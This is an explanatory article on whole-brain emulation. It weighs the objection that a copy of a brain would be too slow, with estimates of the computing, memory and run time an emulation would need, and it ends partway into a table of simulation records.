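# Whole-brain emulation as a route to human-level AI, and the objection that it would be too slow

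## What is whole-brain emulation, and what does it mean to call it too slow?

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model, and run the model so that it behaves as the original brain would. Science fiction writers usually call it uploading. Its appeal as a route to human-level AI (a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people do) is that engineers would be copying something that already works, so they wouldn't need a theory of intelligence first. The standard account is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University that grew out of a two-day expert workshop. Nobody has yet emulated a human or mouse brain.

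People have long complained that such a copy would be too slow. They can mean that the first copy would take a long time to arrive, or that a copy would need weeks to do an afternoon's thinking, and they often also worry about cost and reliability. An argument that works for one of these concerns may not work for another.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons joined at about 170 trillion synapses, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong. A neuron is a cell that receives signals on a tree of branching fibres, its dendrites, and sends them out along a longer fibre, its axon. It keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower that voltage, and when it passes a threshold the cell fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that runs the length of the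 axon. Spikes from a given cell look much alike, so their timing and rate carry most of the information. Neurons in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, fire only about one to five times a second.

A synapse is the junction where an axon meets the next neuron. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and moves the receiving cell's voltage towards or away from its threshold. The strength of this effect varies widely between synapses and changes with experience. The brain learns and remembers through these changes and through the growth and loss of synapses, which neuroscientists together call plasticity.

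A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and the fruit fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

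A connectome is a wiring diagram. Nearly all connectomes are made with electron microscopes, which show shape but very little chemistry, so they don't reveal which receptor molecules sit at a synapse, how easily a given neuron fires, or by what rule a synapse strengthens. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* makes a similar distinction between two parts of the problem. The first is reading out the state of a particular brain, which resembles knowing the weights of an artificial neural network. The second is knowing the rules by which neurons compute and change, without which even a perfect scan is useless.

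### From tissue to a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom divide whole-brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation. To scan a brain, a laboratory preserves it with chemicals, cuts it into very thin slices and photographs every slice. This destroys the brain. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across or less, and the workshop's rough consensus was that the images would have to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

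Translation turns the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, fills gaps where a slice is missing, traces each fibre from slice to slice, finds the synapses and sorts the cells into types. The next step is harder because it involves estimating numbers that no image shows directly, such as the strength of each synapse. The result is a database with an entry for every object that the model will contain.

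In the last stage, a computer loads the inventory and repeatedly applies the equations for neurons and synapses, moving the whole model forward a small step in time with each pass. This takes memory to hold the model's state, processors to update it, and fast links between the processors, since a spike in one part of the model may affect another. Because a brain constantly receives signals from the eyes, skin and gut and sends signals to muscles, the emulator must also supply either a simulated body in a virtual environment or a robot. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain and some parts of the body would be enough.

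In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues divided the work into different stages: recording the brain's activity while the animal is alive, mapping its structure after death, then modelling and embodiment. They included recording because researchers still did not know how much of a neuron's function can be deduced from an image of it, a question the 2008 roadmap had left open. No instrument can record every neuron in a human head, so the plan is to learn how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can hope to measure both, and then apply this to larger brains. An estimate of how long emulation would take to build has to include this research as well as the microscope time.

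### Emulation, simulation and neural-network copy

The difference between emulating a brain and merely simulating one decides what the slowness is supposed to buy. In Sandberg and Bostrom's usage a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the causes inside it, at some chosen level of detail. They give a stricter version in a footnote. Take a system with an internal state x, which moves forward by a rule f:

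x(t+1) = f(input, x(t)), with output g(x(t)).

A second system has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from a close enough state and receives the same inputs. It is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f once the states of the two systems are matched one to one. The similarity in outputs must not be due to the design of G.

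Taken literally, this definition would rule out emulating brains. Even a circuit of three neurons can behave chaotically, so two runs from almost identical starting points diverge until they no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that met this standard would follow a course that the original brain might have followed, but it would not predict the original's thoughts days ahead.

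Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions, and it may be convincing on topics the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information, because a few hundred pages of text are compatible with a vast number of different brains.

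The diary model is an example of a neural-network copy, an artificial network trained to reproduce a person's behaviour or a brain's recorded activity without copying each neuron. Such copies can be quick and cheap, so the objection about slowness mostly doesn't apply to them. But this approach removes the main reason to expect the copy to keep behaving like the original in situations outside its training data.

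In practice the distinction is a matter of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models separately on their wiring, share of neurons, cell types, plasticity, chemistry and timing, and they reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original brain's neurons. Size alone is little evidence that a model works like a brain. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung complained in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* that anyone can run a huge number of equations and call the result brain-like, and that the large supercomputer projects of the time had no well-defined criterion of success.

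### The case for copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom's argument starts from computability. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that follows a finite table of rules. It can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. The physical Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical process can. If the thesis is true and brain activity is a physical process, then some program can reproduce that activity.

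The physicist Roger Penrose disputes this premise, arguing that the brain exploits unknown laws of quantum physics that no computer can follow. *The Turing Test, 1950*, from The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, traces this dispute back to Turing's own worries about quantum mechanics. Even Searle, who denied in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the mind is a computer program, accepted there that a computer could simulate the brain's operations. Sandberg and Bostrom also need slightly less than full computability, since it would be enough if whatever is uncomputable in the brain made no difference to behaviour.

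Emulation is appealing because, they argue, one could run a copy of a brain without knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, or how the whole produces intelligence. One would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. For example, synchronised rhythms among neurons may turn out to be essential for binding the features of an object into one percept. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of the neurons and connections will produce them, even if the programmers have never heard of them. Turing had made a similar point in a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, saying that one can put a seed in the ground and get a plant without understanding germination. A critic of emulation, writing in The New Atlantis, agreed that a completely accurate model of the brain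 could leave us no wiser about the mind, but found this disappointing.

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, the economist Robin Hanson observed that ordinary AI needs a working substitute for everything useful that a whole brain does, while emulation needs one only for what a brain cell does for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out. That job looks fairly simple in the early stages of sight and hearing, where modellers have had some success. Hanson bet that cells would prove simpler to model than brains, but acknowledged that the bet could fail. Evolution might have missed a simple way to build an intelligence, and its own solution might depend on complicated cells that are hard to simplify.

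Knowing "only the parts and their local rules" is harder than it sounds. The rules include how a neuron responds within milliseconds, which biophysicists know well, and how its synapses change over hours and weeks, which is still poorly understood. A copy that lacks the rules for synaptic change cannot form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation needs some functional understanding, if only to tell which data matter and to test whether the model works.

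The argument also depends on there being a level of detail below which a model can ignore the particulars. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A physicist can model a laser's light accurately without following individual atoms, because the large-scale behaviour does not depend on the small-scale details. Turbulent fluid lacks scale separation, so predicting it means simulating everything down to the smallest eddies. If brains have scale separation at, say, the level of synapses, a model can replace the molecules inside a synapse with a short formula. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

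They also concede that even if a Turing machine could compute what a brain does, this would not show that the computation is feasible. A Turing machine has unlimited memory and time, so their roadmap treats "simulation tractability", the claim that a computer someone could actually build could handle the computation, as a separate assumption. One can grant them computability, local rules and scale separation and still think that the copy would be hopelessly slow.

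### What Turing called slow

The best-known early version of the objection comes from Turing's report *Intelligent Machinery*, written in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory and unpublished in his lifetime. Turing suggested that one way to build a thinking machine would be to take a whole man and replace all his parts with machinery. The result would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and wheels, as well as "some sort of 'electronic brain'". He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but set it aside as "altogether too slow and impracticable".

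In this passage, Turing uses "slow" to describe the method of producing the machine, not the speed of its thinking. Building it would be a tremendous undertaking, and the result would be immense. The machine would have to roam the countryside to learn, at some risk to the public, and it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. Turing proposed instead working on a brain without much of a body and trying it on games, languages, cryptography and mathematics. The passage doesn't describe emulation in the modern sense, since the method involves no scanning and Turing leaves open what goes on inside the electronic brain.

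Turing took the opposite view on running speed. In the same report, he wrote that nerves are compact, durable and economical, while electronic circuits have one advantage, speed, so great that it might outweigh the others. Turing (1950), the paper that introduced the imitation game, stated that the parts of a computer corresponding to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Turing regarded this as a "margin of safety" against losses of speed elsewhere. In that paper he was worried about the labour of programming. At a thousand digits of program a day each, sixty people would need fifty years to write the program, and "some more expeditious method" seemed desirable. In his 1951 radio talk, he said that the machines of the day might well be fast enough to imitate a brain, but that they lacked the storage and nobody knew what program to store.

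The thousandfold margin compares one component with one neuron, but all of a brain's neurons work at the same time. If a single component a thousand times faster than a neuron had to do the work of 86 billion neurons in turn, it would be 86 million times slower than the brain. This example oversimplifies, since modern computers have many components working in parallel, but it explains how somebody can accept Turing's figure and still expect a slow emulation. A Lifeboat Foundation blog post (2013) makes the same point, that signal speed does not equate to processing speed.

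### Four claims under one complaint

The claim that emulation is too slow to build is the closest to Turing's. It concerns the years between the decision to make an emulation and the day it first runs, including the time to learn the rules of neurons, scan a brain and test the method on animals. This delay is a decisive objection only if some other kind of AI would arrive first or the reason for wanting an emulation would lapse, and if more money could not make up the time. Money can shorten some steps. Twice as many microscopes finish a scan in about half the time, but preparing the tissue takes several weeks regardless of the number of microscopes. The delay also applies mostly to the first copy, since a second copy of the same person can be made by duplicating a file.

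How slowly an emulation runs is a separate matter, and the standard measure is the slowdown factor, which is computing time divided by the brain time simulated. A factor of 1 is real time, and a factor of 120 means that one second of brain activity takes two minutes to compute. Multiplying the hours in a day's work by this factor gives the computing time needed. The last column below assumes 230 working days in the year and a computer that runs round the clock but skips the emulated worker's evenings and weekends.

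| Slowdown factor | One second of thought | An eight-hour working day | A year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 8 hours | 77 days |
| 10 | 10 seconds | 80 hours | 2.1 years |
| 120 | 2 minutes | 40 days | 25 years |
| 4.3 million | 50 days | about 3,900 years | about 900,000 years |

At a slowdown factor of 10, an emulated analyst who starts at nine on Monday morning finishes Monday's work at five on Thursday afternoon. For many jobs, that delay is only a nuisance. At a factor of 120, roughly that of a 2024 run of 86 billion simplified neurons, a reply that takes a person two seconds to think of takes four minutes, and a day's work takes about 40 days. At a factor of 4.3 million, the emulation is useless as a worker. These figures may understate the delay, because a faithful copy of a human brain would presumably need sleep. If the computer has to simulate the nights as well, each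 working day takes three times as long, or 10 days at a factor of 10 and 120 days at a factor of 120.

A slowdown factor applies only to a particular model on a particular machine. For slowness to count against emulation in general, the factor must stay high on the best computer anyone could build by the time a scan is ready, and for the simplest model that still behaves like the original. The work must also be of a kind that cannot wait. A single slow run is not enough to establish any of these conditions. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* projects that an emulation on a suitable cluster could reach about five times human speed, at which eight hours of work would take 96 minutes.

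Under that same projection, computing would cost roughly $40,000 an hour, so a copy could be fast and still too expensive. An hour of the emulation's thought costs the machine's hourly price multiplied by the slowdown factor. That is $40,000 at real time and $8,000 at five times faster, against perhaps $200 for a senior human professional. An emulation could also be slow but cheap. If a machine rented for $10 an hour and ran the emulation ten times slower than real time, an hour of thought would cost $100, half the professional's rate. The cost objection holds only if the emulation remains more expensive than a person or another AI system doing the same work. It is weaker when the buyer will accept only one particular person.

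The claim that a copy would be unreliable is separate from the claim that it would be too slow. The Lifeboat Foundation post argues bluntly that a scan captures dead tissue, that the copy will be imperfect, and that nobody knows how to get from there to a living mind. Turing had considered a more careful version in 1950. A small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to what the neuron sends out, so a digital machine, which rounds everything, might seem unable to imitate a nervous system. Turing answered with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print. But if asked for the value of pi, it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with sensible probabilities, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines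 apart.

That is a good answer to random error, and it anticipates Sandberg and Bostrom's standard that errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. It is a weaker answer to errors that all push the same way. If the model's rule for strengthening synapses is slightly wrong, it is constantly wrong at every synapse, and the effects can accumulate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares the likely result to the effects of long-term drug use, where the person is still recognisable but their learning, moods and personality have shifted. So the claim that the copy would be unreliable holds if such errors are large enough to matter over the period the copy is meant to work, and if testing cannot find and remove them.

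The four claims are separate, but they all depend on the level of detail in the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels, from whole mental functions at the top to quantum interactions at the bottom. Most of their workshop's participants expected to need something between the fourth, a network of simple spiking neurons, and the sixth, which adds electrical detail and chemical concentrations inside each cell. The computing load rises steeply with more detail. If a critic shows that simple neurons would fail to preserve the person, the extra detail needed would also make the copy slower and more expensive, and probably lengthen the scan. Defenders who simplify the neurons to make the emulation run fast should provide some evidence that the simplified brain still behaves like a brain. The factor of 120 comes from simplified neurons, and nobody has shown that the model could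 do any part of the day's work that would take it forty days.

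## How much computing would a copy of a human brain need?

Nearly every estimate multiplies the number of parts in the model by the number of arithmetic operations needed to update one part once, and then by the number of updates in a second of brain time. The result, in FLOP/s (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second), is the speed a computer would have to sustain to run the copy in real time. A computer with a tenth of that speed would take at least 10 seconds to simulate one second of brain time.

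The calculation is easy, but people disagree about which numbers to use because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail a copy has to keep.

### Five levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom did the sum for most of the eleven levels of detail in their 2008 roadmap. Five of them show the spread. (10¹⁵ is 1 followed by 15 zeros, and a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes.)

| Level of detail | Parts to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | Total in FLOP/s | Memory |
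|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁵ | 0.05 petabytes |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ as printed | 8 petabytes |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²² | 10 petabytes |
| Metabolism | 10¹⁸ chemical quantities | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 1,000 petabytes |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹¹ petabytes |

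The population model lumps neurons into 100 million groups and tracks the average activity of each group. The spiking model includes every neuron and connection and updates them each millisecond. The electrophysiological model divides each neuron into about 10,000 electrically linked compartments and tracks ten quantities in each. The metabolic model uses finer compartments and also tracks a hundred chemical concentrations in each. The model in the last row tracks every relevant molecule in steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second.

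The spiking row contains an arithmetic error: 10¹⁵ connections times 10 operations times 1,000 steps is 10¹⁹, but the printed total is 10¹⁸. Carlsmith (2020) points this out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The error happens to matter little, because the more recent count of 170 trillion synapses gives 1.7 × 10¹⁸, close to the printed figure. The electrophysiology row has a similar problem. Its label gives 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, which would make 10²¹. The printed total of 10²² follows only if each compartment needs 1,000 operations at every one of its ten steps per millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom offered these entries as order-of-magnitude guesses and called them "quite debatable", so the totals should not be relied on to within a factor of ten.

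Their totals leave out the simulated body and its surroundings. They estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would need several hundred trillion FLOP/s, which is small compared with their estimates for every brain model except the population model.

The molecular row is best read as the level of detail at which copying a brain stops making sense. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulations of individual atoms typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds of real time, and a few microseconds on the best hardware, while an ion channel (a pore in the cell's membrane) may take milliseconds to open. They consider it infeasible to simulate even a single neuron at that level.

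### What one neuron costs

The gap between the spiking and electrophysiology rows comes largely from the choice of neuron model. The cheapest in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has one changing quantity, the membrane voltage V:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

The incoming current I raises or lowers the voltage V, R is the membrane's resistance, and V leaks back towards its resting value V_rest at a rate set by τ. When V crosses a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. This model leaves out the neuron's shape and its ion channels.

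The Izhikevich model adds a second variable for the cell's recovery after a spike, and four parameters that can be set to produce bursts, chattering and other firing patterns that the simpler model does not reproduce. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which comes from experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre, describes how sodium and potassium channels open and close at rates that depend on the voltage. A multi-compartment model applies such equations separately to several segments of the cell, so a branch of the dendrites can respond on its own before the cell body does.

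The first three figures below are Eugene Izhikevich's counts from 2004, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce. The last comes from the data behind the 2025 report. The right-hand column multiplies each figure by 86 billion neurons.

| Neuron model | Operations per millisecond | All neurons in a human brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 10¹⁵ |
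| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | 3,450 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Izhikevich credited his own model with reproducing 21 features of real neurons, against 19 for Hodgkin-Huxley, with about a hundredth of the arithmetic. But only the Hodgkin-Huxley equations represent the physical causes of the spike, and the difference in arithmetic shrinks when the programmer needs accurate timing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the Izhikevich model can then need hundreds or even thousands of operations per millisecond.

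How many compartments a simulated neuron needs is an open question. Zanichelli and colleagues say that two to five may be enough in many situations, but that very detailed models could need hundreds. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a fully detailed neuron would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing as a single compartment. Simulating the neurons alone would then take between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP/s.

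### Why synapses usually cost more

A human neuron has about 2,000 synapses on average, so simulating the synapses can take more computing than simulating the neurons, even if the synapse model is simpler. The simplest synapse is a fixed number, which the program adds to the receiving neuron's voltage when a spike arrives. More realistic synapses change between spikes. An alpha-function synapse produces a current that rises and then fades. A Tsodyks-Markram synapse also tracks a store of transmitter that each spike partly uses up and that refills over time, so a burst of spikes can weaken the connection for about a second or briefly strengthen it.

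A time-step simulation recalculates these quantities at every step, typically 10,000 times a second, whether or not anything has happened. At about 8 operations per step, one Tsodyks-Markram synapse requires 80,000 FLOP/s. The 2,000 synapses on a neuron then need about 160 million FLOP/s, while the neuron itself needs 3.45 million even with five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments. Using a simpler neuron model would therefore hardly change the total.

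### The two scenarios of 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needed for time-step simulation using two models. The simpler model has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and alpha-function synapses, while the more detailed one has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses. They counted the operations in each model and scaled up by the numbers of neurons and synapses in a roundworm, a fruit fly, a mouse and a human. By their estimate, a single modern graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that also runs most AI, could simulate the brain of a roundworm or a fruit fly. A mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster of GPUs, and a human brain would need one of the largest clusters in existence.

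The underlying figures are in the report's public *Data Repository* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2026). Working from those files, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives the richer human scenario as follows:

- neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million FLOP/s = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 FLOP/s = 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. This almost matches the roadmap's spiking row once the slip is corrected, but partly by coincidence. The newer estimate assumes about a sixth as many synapses but ten times as many updates per second, and these differences partly offset each other.

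Both scenarios leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulators (chemicals that change the behaviour of whole groups of neurons at once) and glia (non-neuronal brain cells that may take part in signalling). Zanichelli and colleagues say that the richer scenario is not an upper bound. They also didn't try to estimate the computing needed to fit the model to experimental data before it runs, because that amount varies too much between models.

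Some of the omitted processes may add little computation. Rough calculations in the memo's appendix, made with the help of the AI model Claude, suggest that simulating long-term plasticity, once its rules were known, would multiply the arithmetic by 1.5 to 3. Most of the processes involved take minutes or hours, so a program can update them rarely. Calcium inside the synapse might be an exception, because it changes within milliseconds and could raise the factor to 5.

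### Matching the brain's work instead of its parts

Carlsmith arrived at a far lower number, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, because he was estimating how much computing would be enough to do the tasks that a human brain does, given the right software. By a task he means a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. He compares the problem to estimating how many bricks it would take to bridge a river by studying an old steel bridge. Studying the old bridge can show that some number of bricks is enough, but the new one needn't have the same design. He explicitly does not require the machine to preserve continuity with a particular person.

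His main method counts spikes arriving at synapses:

- There are between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each receives between 0.1 and 1 spike a second on average.
- Each arriving spike needs between 1 and 100 operations.

Multiplying these figures gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The firing rate in this estimate is lower than the one to five spikes a second that people often quote for the cortex. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes a second in every cortical neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Rates measured with electrodes may also be too high, since electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

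He then adds the computing needed to determine when each neuron fires, and to model learning, and argues that both could plausibly fit within the same range. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, and gives a probability below 10% that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He interviewed more than 30 experts, but he is a philosopher by training and stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

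The richer 2025 scenario's estimate is 14,000 times higher than the 10¹⁵ operations per second that Carlsmith's method gives for 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike a second and 10 operations per spike. Most of that gap comes from how often synapses are updated and has little to do with philosophy. The 2025 scenario has a similar number of synapses (1.7 × 10¹⁴) and operations per update (8), but it updates each synapse 10,000 times a second, while Carlsmith's method counts operations only when a synapse receives a spike.

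The estimates still differ after that correction. Simulating the five-compartment neurons alone takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 300 times Carlsmith's central figure. An emulation needs this detail because it is meant to reproduce the causal processes inside each neuron. A system that only has to perform the brain's tasks can replace each neuron with any formula that sends the right signals onward, or do the tasks without simulating neurons at all.

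Carlsmith's figure may still be too low. Several research groups have trained artificial networks to predict the output of a single neuron, and these networks need between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell. If every cell in the brain needed that much, the total would be between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP/s. One group needed a seven-layer network to reproduce a detailed model of one cortical neuron millisecond by millisecond. Carlsmith gave little weight to the retinal examples, and a trained network may not be the most efficient way to imitate a cell. These results still give reason to doubt that one addition per spike captures what a neuron does.

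By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A brain running on 20 watts at body temperature could therefore perform at most about 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations a second, according to a calculation by Sandberg that Carlsmith cites. Emulation at the roadmap's metabolic level needs several hundred times as many operations a second. If the principle applies to the brain in this way, such an emulation would do far more arithmetic than the brain itself could be using to think, and nearly all of it would simulate chemistry.

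### Updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it

An emulation can get much of Carlsmith's saving while keeping its synapse model. Between spikes, the quantities in a Tsodyks-Markram synapse decay along known curves. A time-step simulation computes each curve in thousands of tiny steps. An event-driven simulation waits until a spike arrives, then calculates the current values from the elapsed time and applies the effect of the spike. That takes about 100 operations, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*. At one spike a second, the synapse needs about 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000.

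Simulating all the brain's synapses then takes 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Simulating the neurons still takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because the voltage in a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron changes continuously and the program has to keep updating it. The total falls by a factor of about 44, from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the neurons now account for most of it. Tripling the firing rate would add only about a tenth to the total.

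Zanichelli and colleagues put the saving at several orders of magnitude for every animal they studied, even in the richer scenario. The computing requirements above rule out a saving that large for a human brain, because the neurons would limit it to a factor of about 47 even if the synapses required no computing. The memo's estimate is a factor of 10 to 50 in practice. The lower end is easier to defend because nobody has measured the overhead of delivering spikes across tens of thousands of chips.

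Sandberg and Bostrom had been less impressed by the method. In slightly simplified form, they compared these costs for one second of brain time:

- time-step: u·N/dt + s·F·N·p
- event-driven: e·F·N·p

N is the number of neurons, dt the length of a step, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. Updating a neuron takes an amount of computation u, and delivering a spike to a synapse takes s. All the work of handling one spike at one synapse, including managing the queue of waiting spikes, takes e. With one spike a second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, N/dt and F·N·p both equal 10,000 N, so they concluded that the two methods would be about equally fast. But the time-step program in this comparison already ignores a synapse until a spike arrives. The large savings in computation appear only in comparison with a program that updates every synapse at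 every step, as in the 2025 scenarios.

Event-driven simulation also has practical limits. When a large, densely connected network fires often, managing the event queue can take as much computing as the method saves. GPU software for it is still scarce. Neuromorphic chips suit it better because they compute only when spikes occur, but the Hala Point system at Sandia National Laboratories holds only 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, little more than 1% of a human brain's neurons and less than 0.1% of its synapses.

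### Memory becomes the limit

Reducing the arithmetic doesn't reduce the storage needed, because the computer must keep the strength and target of every synapse ready for the next spike, even if the synapse has been silent for a minute. The richer scenario needs about 16 bytes per synapse, or 2.7 petabytes for 170 trillion synapses. Simulating long-term plasticity roughly doubles that, because the computer must also store traces of each synapse's recent history. Storing some of the numbers less precisely brings the total back down to between 3.5 and 4.5 petabytes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates about 100 bits per synapse for the wiring, which comes to about 2 petabytes.

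The Nvidia H100, a GPU that AI companies have used in very large numbers, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and can do about 67 trillion operations a second on its general-purpose circuits. The event-driven version of the richer scenario would need fewer than 5,000 H100s for its arithmetic but about 34,000 to hold its 2.7 petabytes of data, so most of the chips would be needed for their memory.

Moving the data is an even worse problem for the time-step version. Reading 16 bytes from every synapse 10,000 times a second means moving 27 billion gigabytes a second. An H100 can move roughly 3,000 gigabytes a second, so this would take about nine million chips. Event-driven simulation also reduces the data traffic, because it accesses a synapse only when a spike arrives. For large models, that may matter more than the saving in arithmetic.

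Memory is a persistent limit because its speed and capacity have grown more slowly than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues cite figures showing that, every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6 times and the speed of links between chips 1.4 times. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes, 540 times as much, but over 42,000 times the processing power.

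In 2005, Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. Storing the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes of memory, far more than he had, so his program regenerated the connections from a formula whenever it needed them. An emulation can't do this, because its wiring has to match that of a particular brain.

### The largest computers of 2026

The fastest machine on the November 2026 TOP500 list of supercomputers is LineShine in Shenzhen, which sustains 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). El Capitan is second with 1.8 × 10¹⁸, and all 500 machines together reach 1.96 × 10¹⁹. The time-step form of the richer scenario would need six times LineShine's speed, or about 70% of the combined speed of all 500 machines. The event-driven form would need about a seventh of LineShine's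 speed.

Those scores are for 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than a brain model is likely to need. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that LineShine reaches 7.9 × 10¹⁸ on a test that allows less precise numbers. But both tests consist of dense, orderly matrix arithmetic, while an emulation would have to deliver spikes to synapses scattered all over memory. On HPCG, another benchmark in the same report, which uses sparse data and much more memory traffic, LineShine reaches 2.2 × 10¹⁶, a hundredth of its headline speed. Simulating neurons would be more like the matrix tests and simulating synapses more like HPCG, so the headline speed alone isn't enough to tell whether the machine would keep up with a brain.

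El Capitan could hold the 2.7 petabytes of synapse data in half its memory. With plasticity stored at full precision, the synapse data would fill all of it and leave no room for the neurons. Many large machines have much less memory. Lux, which joined the TOP500 list in November, has 1.1 petabytes of GPU memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

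AI data centres are much bigger. The two largest sites that the research group Epoch AI tracks, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together have the computing power of 2.1 million H100s, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). At 67 trillion operations per second each, that is 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, ten times what the richer scenario needs without event-driven savings. This conversion is generous to the data centres, because companies rate these chips by their AI performance, much of which comes from special circuits for multiplying dense matrices that are no use to a brain simulation. Some published comparisons are too hopeful for the same reason. Zanichelli and colleagues credit the original Colossus cluster, with its 100,000 H100s, with more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but its general-purpose circuits provide about a fifteenth of that.

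About fifteen H100s could supply Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. All 96 sites in Epoch AI's count add up to 15.8 million H100s, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s on the same conversion. Emulating a single brain would take about ten times that total at the roadmap's electrophysiology level and about ten thousand times that total at its metabolic level.

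## How fast do brain simulations run, and could one keep up with a person?

Dividing the computation a simulation needs by a computer's rated speed gives the shortest possible run time, and real simulations take far longer. The fastest published run of a model with as many neurons as a human brain was about 120 times slower than real time, but small pieces of simulated cortex now run more than 20 times faster than living tissue. Most of the difference comes from the time chips spend fetching data and passing messages. The argument over how fast an emulation could run is largely about how much of that time engineers can eliminate.

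### The measured record

A slowdown factor below 1 means the model ran faster than a living brain. A "point" neuron is a simple model of a neuron, with no internal geometry, and a node is one of the linked computers inside a supercomputer. The rows up to 2007 come from a survey by Sandberg and Bostrom. The K computer's figure comes from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an early description of the software used for the 2024 run.

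| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
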